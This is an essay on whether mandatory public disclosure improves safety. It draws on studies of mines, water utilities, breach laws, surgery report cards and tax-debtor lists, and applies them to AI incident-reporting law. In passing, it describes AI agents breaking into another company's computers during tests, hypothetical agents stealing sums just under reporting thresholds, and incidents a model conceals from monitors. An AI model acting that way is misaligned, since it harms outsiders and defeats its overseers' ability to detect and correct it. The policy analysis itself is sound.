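In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a clause in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Any company that files reports with the SEC and owns an American mine must now list the mine's serious safety violations in its quarterly and annual reports. If an inspector issues an imminent-danger order, an American company has four business days to announce it. The rule has no materiality test, so companies must list even violations that investors might not care about.

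The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had published all of this information online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. The clause therefore changed who was likely to see information that was already public.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compares mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't, before and after the rule. The figures below come from the 2016 draft, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, which covers 2,726 mines subject to the rule and 23,533 other mines from 2002 to 2013.

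| Outcome | Change at mines whose owners had to report |
| --- | --- |
| Violations found per hour of inspection | 11% fall |
| Serious injuries per hour worked | 13% fall |
| Coal mined per hour worked | 7.1% fall |

A serious injury here means one that caused a death, a permanent disability or at least a week off work. At the average rate, a company with 1,000 miners would have 14 or 15 a year, so the rule would prevent about two. The lost productivity raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. For a coal company of that size with $400 million in revenue, that would be about $3.6 million a year, or a little under $2 million per injury prevented. (This is only a rough guide, because it combines the costs of coal mines with the injuries of all mines.)

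Minor violations, which companies don't have to publish, also fell at these mines, which suggests that inspectors weren't going easier on them by recording serious violations as minor ones. Christensen and colleagues also checked whether the disaster had simply frightened companies with public investors more than others. They looked at an earlier disaster, in 2006, which led to a safety law covering all mines, and found that the two groups of mines did not diverge then. They found no sign that companies sold their most dangerous mines to private owners, though companies did become somewhat more likely to close the mines with the most injuries.

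### Why old facts mattered to new readers

The agency's website made it hard to judge a company because it listed mines individually, often under a subsidiary's name, and the average company in the study owned 24. Berkshire Hathaway, known mainly for insurance and investing, owned several through a power company owned by its energy subsidiary. The new rule made each owner compile its own record, publish it where investors already looked, and have senior managers certify the report containing it.

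Investors seem to have noticed the announcements. Before the rule, an imminent-danger order posted on the agency's website had no detectable effect on the owner's share price. Once the owner also had to announce the order, the price fell by an average of 0.7% over five days. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $70 million, nearly half the fines the agency imposed on the entire industry in 2011. The fall was largest for a company's first announcement. Mutual funds also sold shares after these announcements, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly.

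The share-price results are much less certain than the fall in violations, since they are based on about 200 announcements and are only weakly significant. Managers may also have improved safety because they felt ashamed, or because they had to look at the totals every quarter.

This suggests that a notice of an AI incident on a state agency's website might achieve little until it also appears somewhere that customers or investors already read. But mine owners did not decide what went into their record, because government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write up the violations.

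### Water utilities with nowhere to lose customers to

In 1996 Congress required local water utilities to give their customers a yearly report on water quality, including any violations of the legal limits. The first reports covered 1998. Utilities serving up to 500 people only had to provide the report on request. Larger ones had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it to customers, so researchers could compare utilities on either side of each threshold.

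Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 Massachusetts water systems and found that those required to mail reports cut their violations by 30% to 44%. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, examined 46,900 systems nationwide from 1990 to 2001. Violations of health standards fell by about 33%, and the improvement lasted for the four years of disclosure that the data cover. Because such violations were already uncommon, this was roughly four fewer per 100 systems each year. Nationally, having to publish a report seemed to matter more than how the system delivered it.

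Customers could do little to punish a bad utility. Nearly all of these utilities are local monopolies, and half are publicly owned. Even if every household switched to bottled water for drinking, a utility would lose only about 3% of its sales. Political pressure is possible, but Baker and colleagues found no difference in the effect between richer and poorer areas, or between Democratic and Republican ones. They think it more likely that preparing the reports led managers to improve water treatment, although they had no data on this.

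Utilities had been reporting violations to the authorities for years before 1998, but the improvement came when they had to tell their customers as well. This suggests that confidential reporting is not enough, although a manager can learn from a report that nobody else reads.

The main weakness of the study is its data. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the national database. Utilities also take their own samples, and Baker and colleagues cite earlier research that found some sampled strategically. For example, under a rule that allows bacteria in no more than 5% of a month's samples, a utility that finds bacteria in 3 of its first 40 samples is at 7.5%. Another 20 clean samples would bring it down to exactly 5%, so the published record would show no violation even though the water hadn't changed.

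Baker and colleagues could not check for this, but they did test for another trick, which is to kill more bacteria by adding more disinfectant. The extra disinfectant creates by-products that may cause cancer, but violations for those by-products didn't rise.

### Companies that had to admit data breaches

By the end of 2009, 45 states had passed laws requiring companies to tell people when their personal data had leaked. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the laws' different starting dates to estimate their effect on identity theft reported to the FTC. The published estimate is a 6.1% fall, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). A draft of the paper put the fall at 5.7%, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 9.8%. An early version, using data up to 2007, put it at just 2%, according to Schneier's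 *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The laws therefore probably do reduce identity theft, but only by a little. A 5.7% fall would save about $87 million a year.

Part of the reason is that most identity theft doesn't start with a company. Surveys at the time traced 12% to 35% of it to businesses, and thieves also use stolen wallets and post. Another reason is that people often ignored the notices. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring.

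Companies may also have little to fear from their customers. Hackers stole about 56 million payment card numbers from Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain, and a journalist revealed the theft in September 2014. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared sales at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main rival, with sales at 114 stores farther away. Customers near a Lowe's could easily switch, so if the news drove people away, sales should have fallen more at those stores. Over the following weeks, they did not fall detectably more.

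Hydari and colleagues go too far when they conclude that breach laws may be ineffective, because the loss of customers that is supposed to motivate companies didn't happen. Their sales estimate is imprecise and is consistent with a relative fall of up to about 18%. Their estimate for customer visits is more precise and rules out a fall of more than about 5%. But Home Depot's stores sold about $80 billion of goods a year, so even a 2% fall would have cost it $1.6 billion in annual sales.

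Breach laws also differ in whom firms must notify. Kesari points out in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that some laws require firms to notify regulators or credit agencies as well as customers, and that enforcement varies. An average effect across all states could hide laws that work well and others that do nothing.

### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

Hospital report cards show how publishing a safety record can do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rate for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with similar patients elsewhere. Some patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them. But providers also avoided very ill patients, and overall the report cards raised costs and worsened health, particularly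 for the sickest.

A surgeon's record can improve while more people die if the surgeon turns away very ill patients. In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients are fairly healthy and 20 are very ill. With surgery, the risk of dying is 1% for the fairly healthy and 10% for the very ill, but the very ill face a 20% risk without it.

| | Surgeon operates on everyone | Surgeon refuses the very ill |
| --- | --- | --- |
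| Published death rate | 2.8% | 1% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 2.8 | 4.8 |

Both states adjusted the published rates for how ill the patients were. But a surgeon can see signs of risk that the formula leaves out, and can turn away patients who have them. An AI developer could similarly improve its record by testing its agents only on tasks that are unlikely to go wrong.

### Factories that estimated their own pollution

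Since the late 1980s, American factories that handle large amounts of listed chemicals have had to report how much they release each year. The EPA publishes the figures by factory in the Toxics Release Inventory.

Studies cited by Romanosky and colleagues found that the companies' share prices fell by an average of 0.3%, or $4.1 million per company, on the day the first figures were published, and that the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions the most. Total reported releases also dropped sharply over the following years, which made the inventory a favourite example of successful disclosure.

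However, factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that the monitors did not always detect the large reductions that factories reported. Some of the reported improvement may therefore not have happened. This also weakens the share-price evidence, because a company whose managers are embarrassed has more reason to underestimate its releases.

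A reporting threshold can create a false improvement even if everybody is honest. For many uses of a chemical, a factory has to report its releases once it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it can stop reporting, and its published releases drop to zero although its actual releases hardly change. The thresholds in AI incident laws could have the same effect. If developers had to report only thefts above $1 million, reports could fall because AI agents had started stealing smaller amounts, such as $900,000 at a time.

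### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants letter grades for hygiene, which they had to display where diners could see them. Inspectors set the grades, so restaurants were publishing a record they hadn't written. Jin and Leslie reported in 2003 that hygiene scores had risen by about 5%, that an A grade raised a restaurant's revenue by about 5%, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted grades, often citing the fall in admissions.

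Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, argue that the grades did not cause that fall. Southern California had just had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, mainly from contaminated eggs, and cases were already dropping before grading began. In 1998, reported salmonella cases fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by about 40% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

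Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. The imaginary grades appeared to cut admissions by about 24%, compared with 27% for the real grades in Los Angeles. Because the analysis found nearly the same effect in counties where nothing had changed, it can't show that the grades worked.

In their reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) stand by their conclusion but acknowledge that the fall in food poisoning in Los Angeles is not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. Ho and colleagues had conceded in an earlier version of their paper that better designs lack the statistical power to detect even a substantial effect. The claim about food poisoning is therefore unproven, though it may still be true. Ho and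 colleagues did not re-examine the findings on hygiene scores and revenue.

Those scores may be somewhat misleading, because inspectors can respond to publicity too. Jin and Leslie's original study found that inspectors became more likely to award scores just above the boundary for a better grade once diners would see the result. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* examined over 700,000 inspections in ten places and found serious problems with how grading worked. The Transparency Policy Project summarises these as grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

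As with the mines, existing information seems to have more influence on diners when it appears where they choose a restaurant. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to put official hygiene scores on restaurants' Yelp pages. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% compared with better ones, and a prominent warning on the worst cut them by another 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to receive a second.

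### Why a careful company can look worse

A company that searches hard for its own failures will find more of them, so it can look more dangerous than a company that doesn't. Suppose two AI developers each run 10 million agent sessions a year and must publish every dangerous incident they find.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous incidents | 100 | 200 |
| Share that its monitoring catches | 80% | 20% |
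| Incidents published | 80 | 40 |

A hospital that compared the two published figures would choose the careless developer, whose agents are twice as dangerous.

The careful developer also has a financial reason to monitor less. If it has 100 incidents, catches and publishes 80 of them, and loses $1 million in business for each one published, then halving its incidents would cut the published number to 40 and save $40 million. Weakening its monitoring until it catches only 20% would cut the published number to 20 and save $60 million, plus the wages of the monitoring staff it lets go.

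The number of reported data breaches rose after states passed breach disclosure laws, because companies had previously been free not to report them. Counting breaches would have made the laws look harmful, so Romanosky and colleagues measured identity theft instead.

One remedy is to measure how well each company detects incidents. Outside testers could plant 50 fake incidents in each developer's systems without telling the staff who monitor them. If the careful developer caught 40 and the careless one caught 10, readers could divide the published figures by those catch rates (80 ÷ 0.8 and 40 ÷ 0.2) and recover the true totals of 100 and 200. A developer that improved its monitoring would no longer look worse for it. Even a rough catch rate would be better than none, though the correction would be imperfect because planted incidents are probably easier to catch than incidents that a model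 conceals.

Another remedy is to make every firm search equally hard for problems. Water utilities must test at set times, and missing a required test is itself a violation, so a utility can't get a clean record by skipping tests. In mining, inspectors do the searching.

### What aviation gains by keeping names secret

The Aviation Safety Reporting System deals with the paradox by removing most of the penalty for reporting. NASA has run the confidential scheme since 1976. It takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally won't fine them or suspend their licence for it. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

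The system has received well over a million reports and has led to warnings about specific hazards. Many people in aviation consider it a great success, and they may well be right, but the evidence that it prevents accidents is much weaker than the evidence that publication made mines safer. The system started everywhere in the United States at once, so researchers can't easily compare airlines that had it with airlines that didn't. Flying also became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better engines, flight simulators and collision warnings. No study seems to have separated the effect of the reports from all of these.

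The system does show that people will report their own mistakes in large numbers when they have little to fear. The FAA relies on the same principle elsewhere. Wei and Heim count at least eight voluntary reporting programmes that it runs for different groups of workers, which is useful because each group sees different things. They also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft are reported. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database of these collisions and added details to another 7%.

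The wildlife database suggests that secrecy isn't always necessary. The FAA planned to keep it closed for fear that publication would discourage reports, but opened it to the public in 2009, and the 91% estimate was published six years later. Airlines have little reason to hide bird strikes, since hardly anyone will blame them. Confidentiality probably matters more when a report suggests that somebody was at fault, as many AI incident reports would.

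When an airliner crashes, federal investigators publish a full report that names the airline. Near misses go into a separate, confidential system, so pilots can admit small mistakes without giving airlines a way to hide large failures.

### What the successful schemes had in common

The table compares the schemes that published results, using four features that might explain why some worked better than others. The entries are judgements, and knowing how a scheme turned out can easily bias them towards the expected answer.

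| Scheme | Fixed definition? | Outside check? | Comparable units? | Audience able to act? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mine safety records | Yes | Strong: inspectors find the violations | Partly: the number depends on how many mines a company owns | Yes: investors | Fewer violations and injuries |
| Drinking-water reports | Yes | Partial: utilities take the samples | Yes: the same legal limits | Barely | Fewer violations |
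| Breach notices | Varies by state | Weak | No | Partly: many people ignored the notices | Small fall in identity theft |
| Heart-surgery report cards | Yes | Partial: providers choose their patients | Partly: adjusted for illness | Yes: patients and their doctors | Worse health for the sickest |
| Toxic Release Inventory | Yes, above a threshold | Weak: factories may estimate | Partly: a pound of one chemical can be far more harmful than a pound of another | Yes: investors and neighbours | Large reported reductions, some of them doubtful |
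| Restaurant grades | Yes | Inconsistent inspectors | Partly: scoring varies | Yes: diners | Higher scores, uncertain effect on illness |

An outside check on what firms report seems to matter most. The mining rule had the strongest check and the most convincing evidence of real improvement, because injuries fell as well as violations. The inventory had a weak check, and in some places its figures improved more than air quality did.

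A fixed definition is necessary but not enough, since most of the schemes that failed also had one. Comparable units matter because raw counts make large companies look worse. A developer with 60 incidents in 10 million sessions has one-fifth the incident rate of a developer with 30 in 1 million, but a list of totals would rank it below the other.

People's ability to act on a disclosure may matter less than it seems. Water utilities improved after disclosure even though their customers had almost no way to punish them. Diners could easily switch restaurants, but there is no clear evidence that disclosure reduced food poisoning.

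The heart-surgery report cards had most of these features and still did harm, because the people being judged could choose which cases counted. A good scheme must also stop companies from choosing what gets measured or how thoroughly anyone checks.

The American incident-reporting rules for AI lack most of these features. They have no outside check, and they don't require companies to report how many sessions their agents ran or what share of incidents their monitoring catches, so even published totals would be hard to compare.

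## How does publicity work on a firm rather than a person?

Publicity can change what firms do as well as what people do, but it seems to work on firms more through lost business than through shame. Slovenian companies paid overdue taxes to stay off a public list. However, investors punish a firm much more for harming its customers or shareholders than for harming strangers, and many of the people an AI incident could hurt are strangers to the developer.

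### Who suffers when a firm loses its good name

A person named on a list of wrongdoers can feel ashamed in front of the neighbours, and will usually keep that name for life. A firm cannot feel shame, so publicity has to work through its managers, owners, staff, customers and lenders. The managers responsible may have left by the time the news comes out, and the firm can change its name. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in 1996, killing 110 people, the airline merged with a smaller carrier and took that carrier's name, AirTran.

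When a firm's misconduct becomes public, the losses often fall on people who had nothing to do with it. Suppose a chief executive who owns 0.1% of an AI developer skips two months of safety tests to earn an $8 million bonus. If this becomes known and the company's value falls by $5 billion, the executive loses $5 million and is still $3 million ahead. The other shareholders, including some who bought their shares long after the tests were skipped, lose almost $5 billion, and an engineer who joined last month may lose her job.

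### Tax debtors on public lists

Some governments publish the names of both people and companies with unpaid taxes, which allows an unusual comparison between the two. Twenty-three American states had such lists online in January 2015.

Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2015), in *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, wrote to 34,334 people whom Kansas, Kentucky and Wisconsin had already listed as tax delinquents. They randomised the letters' contents, telling some debtors that other households nearby were getting the letter too and others that no other household in the area was. If the first group paid more often, it was probably because they minded their neighbours knowing.

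Ten weeks later, people who owed up to $2,273 were 2.1 percentage points more likely to have paid if their neighbours had also received the letter. That is about a fifth of the average repayment rate. For larger debts the effect was close to zero. A reminder about interest and penalties raised repayment by 0.7 percentage points whatever the size of the debt. Most people would probably pay a few hundred dollars to protect their reputation among their neighbours, but not $50,000. Perez-Truglia and Troiano quote a Vermont tax official who noticed that people with debts of $450,000 or $1.2 million often "just don't care".

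The experiment can't show how well the lists themselves work, because everyone in it was already on one. The debtors in Kentucky had owed the money for 2.7 years on average. Anyone who would pay to avoid being listed had paid before the experiment began.

Dwenger and Treber (2018), in *Shaming for Tax Enforcement*, studied a new list in Slovenia that named companies as well as people. In November 2012 the country's parliament passed a law to name every taxpayer who owed more than €5,000 for more than 90 days. The tax office published the first list in April 2013, and its website recorded 874,301 page views that day, in a country of about 2 million people. Because several months passed between the law and the first list, Dwenger and Treber could separate the effect of the threat from the effect of being named.

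A study of a public list of tax debtors estimated how often each taxpayer would have appeared on it in 2012, before it existed. A company that would have appeared half the time had to change its habits to stay off the list, while one that always paid on time did not. Debts fell more at the first kind of company, as expected if the threat of being listed worked. Companies at some risk of appearing cut their old tax debts by about 8.5% in four months. Companies that owed just over €5,000, the threshold for the list, also reduced their debts faster than those that owed just under it, by 3 percentage points a month, which is hard to explain by anything except the list.

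In a simpler calculation, companies cut their debts by 11% and self-employed people by 5%, so companies responded about twice as strongly. The comparison uses this calculation because the monthly method behind the 8.5% gave no clear result for self-employed people.

This doesn't prove that firms are more sensitive to publicity than people are. The self-employed already owed less, and they may have found it harder to borrow the money to pay. Slovenia's list also gave the names and addresses of people who owned more than 25% of a listed company, so part of its effect on companies may have come from the owners' embarrassment. The smallest companies, where there are few people to blame, responded more than medium-sized ones. But the largest companies did too, and service companies responded more than manufacturers and farms, which suggests that managers also worried about losing customers.

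The threat of publication raised €23 million, about 2% of the €1.22 billion that all Slovenian companies owed in old tax debts, although better payment habits may have brought in more later. Publishing the list added little. Dwenger and Treber estimate that listed companies' debts would have fallen by a further 3.2% if every unlisted debtor in the same industry and region had started paying better. On average 39% had, so the extra revenue was about €2.1 million, or just over 1% of what the listed companies owed, and the effect disappeared after two weeks. Of the taxpayers on the second list, 96% had been on the first.

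In both countries, the debtors who owed most hardly responded, but perhaps for different reasons. The Americans with large debts may have decided that their reputation wasn't worth the price. Many of the Slovenian companies probably couldn't pay. The 2,886 companies that would have been on the list every day of 2012 did not reduce their debts at all, and companies with that record were about four times as likely to be in insolvency proceedings as companies that would have been on it for most of the year. Three of the biggest corporate debtors were already bankrupt, according to The Slovenia Times' *Constitutional Review of Tax Debtors Shame List?*

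Governments sometimes add another penalty to publicity for large debts. California publishes the names of its 500 largest tax debtors and threatens to suspend their licences (Angaretis, Galle and colleagues, 2024, *Non-Monetary Sanctions as Tax Enforcement Tools*).

A tax debtor can also get off Slovenia's list by paying. An AI developer can't undo an incident, so a list of past incidents would give it less reason to act once its name was there. A list of unfixed safety problems would work more like Slovenia's, because the developer could remove its name by fixing them.

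### Calculating a reputational loss

Researchers usually measure a company's reputational loss with an *event study*. They take the fall in its share price when the bad news comes out and subtract the part due to movements in the wider market. They also subtract what the company must pay in fines, damages and repairs. The remainder is what investors expect the company to lose because customers, staff or lenders will treat it differently.

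The table works through an invented example of a company worth $10 billion whose shares normally move in line with the market.

| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Fall in the share price over three days | 4% |
| Fall in the whole market over the same days | 1% |
| Fall caused by the news | 3%, or $300 million |
| Minus the fine | $40 million |
| Minus damages to victims | $60 million |
| Minus the cost of repairs | $50 million |
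| Reputational loss | $150 million |

The estimated reputational loss depends heavily on the damages investors expected at the time. If they expected $160 million, the reputational loss was only $50 million. In the United States, news of an investigation, a fine and the lawsuits that follow may come out over several years, so researchers have to guess what investors knew at each stage. Some of the fall in the company's market value may also reflect the loss of profits it had been making from the misconduct.

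The method only works for companies with traded shares. Researchers couldn't have used it on OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but they could now use it on Anthropic.

### Customers, investors and strangers

Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found a setting where expectations mattered less. British financial regulators used to announce a case only once, when it was over, along with the fine. Investors in Britain also rarely sue over such cases. Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements from 2001 to 2011 and kept 40 that concerned listed companies and had not leaked or coincided with other news.

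Companies that had harmed customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable products, lost 2.62% of their value in the three days around the announcement. Companies that had harmed outsiders, for example through weak checks against money laundering, gained 0.24%, which could easily be chance. Across all 40 cases, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines.

These averages come from small groups, 26 cases in the first and 14 in the second. For the outsider cases, the published statistics are consistent with anything from roughly a 2% fall to a 2.5% rise, so harming outsiders may still cost a company something. When Armour and colleagues put back most of the cases they had excluded, the fall for harming customers or investors shrank to 1.32% and was significant in only one of their two statistical tests. The difference between the groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

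Pollution cases fit the same pattern, since most victims of pollution don't do business with the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that American companies that broke environmental laws lost value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. According to a summary with the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, and the first reports of an allegation cut the company's value by 1.69% on average.

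In cases with data on penalties, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value, but the fall in value averaged only 0.62%. The gap is more likely due to the timing of news coverage than to improved reputations, because some cases first appeared in the newspaper at settlement, when investors may already have known about the dispute. Without those cases, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the fall, but this loss was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

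Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019) confirmed the result in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, using both the original data and newer cases, though Wehrly had also worked on the original study. They also found that average legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' value, which is worrying if fines are the main deterrent for polluters.

By contrast, earlier research by Karpoff and Lott attributed over 90% of the cost of fraud against a company's trading partners to lost reputation, according to Mirova. Customers who learn that a company cheats its customers have an obvious reason to leave. They may disapprove if it polluted a river, but the product is as good as before.

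Slovenia's tax list seems to fit this pattern even though unpaid tax harms the state and not the company's customers. Unpaid tax can be a sign that a company is short of cash, which matters to its suppliers and lenders. The effect of publicity may depend on whether the company's trading partners learn something about their own risk, whoever the victim was. OSHA's press releases about unsafe workplaces also fit, since workers who read one learn that they could be hurt.

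### When an AI agent harms outsiders

By this test, the Hugging Face break-in falls between fraud and pollution. Few of OpenAI's customers lost anything, but customers can learn something about a developer's product when its agent breaks into another company, whereas they learn little about a factory's paint when it pollutes a river. A hospital that used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, might reasonably worry about its own network, or about being sued if the model attacked somebody else's.

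The table applies the same reasoning to four kinds of incident. The last column is a guess, because no study has measured reputational losses from AI incidents.

| Incident | Who is harmed | What customers or investors learn | Likely reputational loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model leaks clients' files | Customers | Their own files aren't safe | Large |
| A developer hides a serious failure before selling shares | Investors | They can't trust its statements | Large |
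| An agent on a test breaks into a stranger's computers | Outsiders | The agents they use might do the same | Uncertain |
| A criminal uses a model to defraud pensioners | Outsiders | Very little, since the model still works well for them | Small |

Customers could see the third kind of incident as proof that the agent is capable. A company that buys hacking tools to test its own defences wants them to hack well, provided they stay within the systems they are meant to test.

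If markets don't punish harm to outsiders, fines and damages have to be larger. Suppose an incident does $200 million of harm and has a one-in-four chance of coming to light. For the developer to bear the full cost on average, it has to lose $800 million whenever it is caught. If the victims are its customers, lost business might account for $600 million of that, and fines and damages would have to make up the other $200 million. If the victims are strangers and no customers leave, fines and damages have to make up the whole $800 million. Armour, Mayer and Polo made this argument about banks on VoxEU and concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties.

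American AI law currently does little of this. SB 53's fines are small, and victims have to sue for their own losses and can't recover more than the developer is worth.

### What American law lets a company keep quiet

In the United States, a corporation can't refuse to give evidence against itself the way a person suspected of a crime can. The Supreme Court decided this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) it ruled that a company's president and sole shareholder had to hand over its records even though they might incriminate him. Lawmakers can therefore require an AI developer to report an incident that might expose it to prosecution, although its engineers can still refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them.

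Companies also have weaker claims to privacy than people do. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), AT&T cited a freedom-of-information exemption for "personal privacy" to try to stop a regulator from releasing documents. The Supreme Court held that corporations have no personal privacy under that law. A list of companies that have had AI incidents would therefore raise fewer objections than a list of the engineers involved.

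Companies have a right to free speech, which includes some protection against being forced to speak. The government's best precedent for requiring disclosure is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to mention that a losing client might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, saying that a state can require advertisers to include "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about their services if the requirement reasonably serves to prevent deception and isn't too burdensome. Courts have since disagreed about how far this reasoning extends beyond advertising.

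Two later cases show where a law on AI incidents could run into trouble:

- *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2014, reaffirmed in 2015) concerned minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. Companies had to investigate their suppliers and, in some cases, state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". A federal appeals court struck down the compulsory statement, which it saw as making companies confess to moral responsibility for a war. It left the duty to investigate and file a report mostly intact.
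- *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made large social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Another appeals court found that this probably violated the First Amendment, because it forced companies to express views on contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

A duty to report that an agent entered another company's computers on 11 July would probably survive a legal challenge, because the developer only has to state a fact. Requiring the developer to announce that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is more open to challenge, because the developer may sincerely disagree. SB 53 requires developers to explain why an incident qualifies for reporting, which can involve that kind of judgement, but these reports are confidential and no court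 seems to have ruled on the requirement.

Officials can reduce the legal risk by collecting the facts and publishing the list themselves. The court in the minerals case discussed this option, and the SEC replied that a list in its own name would be less effective. The mine-safety rule, from the same Act as the minerals rule, only makes companies list official findings, without asking them to judge themselves.

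Trade-secret law gives companies another defence. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the government might owe a company compensation if it promised to keep the company's data secret and then released it, but not if the company knew from the start that the government could publish the data. A state that may want to name developers later should therefore put that power in the law before it collects the reports. The date of an incident and the name of the company are unlikely to be trade secrets anyway, but the design of a safeguard may well be.

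### Executives who have to sign

Since firms can pass their losses on to others, lawmakers sometimes try to hold the people in charge responsible. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its regular reports personally. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

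There is little evidence that these signatures make companies more honest. In the summer of 2002, the SEC ordered the heads of the largest listed companies to swear to their accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors barely reacted. Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only banking groups, whose shares rose by 0.3% to 0.6% on average when the executives signed. The rise could mean investors trusted the accounts more, but it doesn't show that the accounts became more accurate.

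Prosecutors also struggle to prove what an executive knew. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rule. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the same fraud.

California doesn't require an executive to sign a company's incident reports. If the state required an executive to swear only that each report is true, the executive would have nothing to fear when the company filed no report. It would be better to make the executive certify every three months that the company has searched its logs in a specified way and reported every incident it found. The executive would then be at risk if staff searched carelessly.

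### Naming a responsible manager

Since 2016, Britain has required banks to give regulators a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If something goes wrong in a manager's area, the regulators can punish them for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter raising concerns about a colleague. When the regulator reviewed the system in 2020, most of the firms it surveyed reported better behaviour, but firms have a reason to tell their regulator that.

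American food and drug law goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees because rats had got into a warehouse. The president, who was fined $250, hadn't caused the problem himself but had the authority to fix it.

The same idea could work at an AI developer if the named person had enough authority. A company might prefer to name its head of safety, who can recommend delaying a model but can't order the delay. That person would take the blame for other people's decisions, and good candidates might refuse the job. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring the company to name whoever has the power to stop a test or a release.

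### Paying people to speak up

Executives can only be held responsible for failures that somebody discovers, and employees are often the first to know. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 41% of the cases in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. In health care, people who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money it recovers. The industries differ in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that rewards help.

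Speaking up is also risky. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name was known, the employee claimed that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their job. SB 53 protects some employees against retaliation but doesn't pay them a reward.

Adding a whistleblower reward would help little while the fines are so low. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. The same share of California's maximum fine for a single violation would be $100,000 to $300,000. An AI researcher with a few million dollars in company shares could lose more than that if news of the violation cut the share price by 10%.

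## Has publicity changed what AI developers do?

Publicity has probably changed what some AI developers do, but there is little direct evidence. The strongest is that companies named in a 2018 audit of face-analysis software soon fixed much of the problem it found. Public scorecards have persuaded some developers to disclose more, but there is little sign that they made any developer safer. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their riskiest work after the break-ins of July 2026, but both had reasons besides bad press to do so, so it's hard to tell how much the publicity mattered.

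### An audit of face-analysis software

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women. The audit, Gender Shades, was published in February 2018 and named the companies.

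In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the first audit's test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

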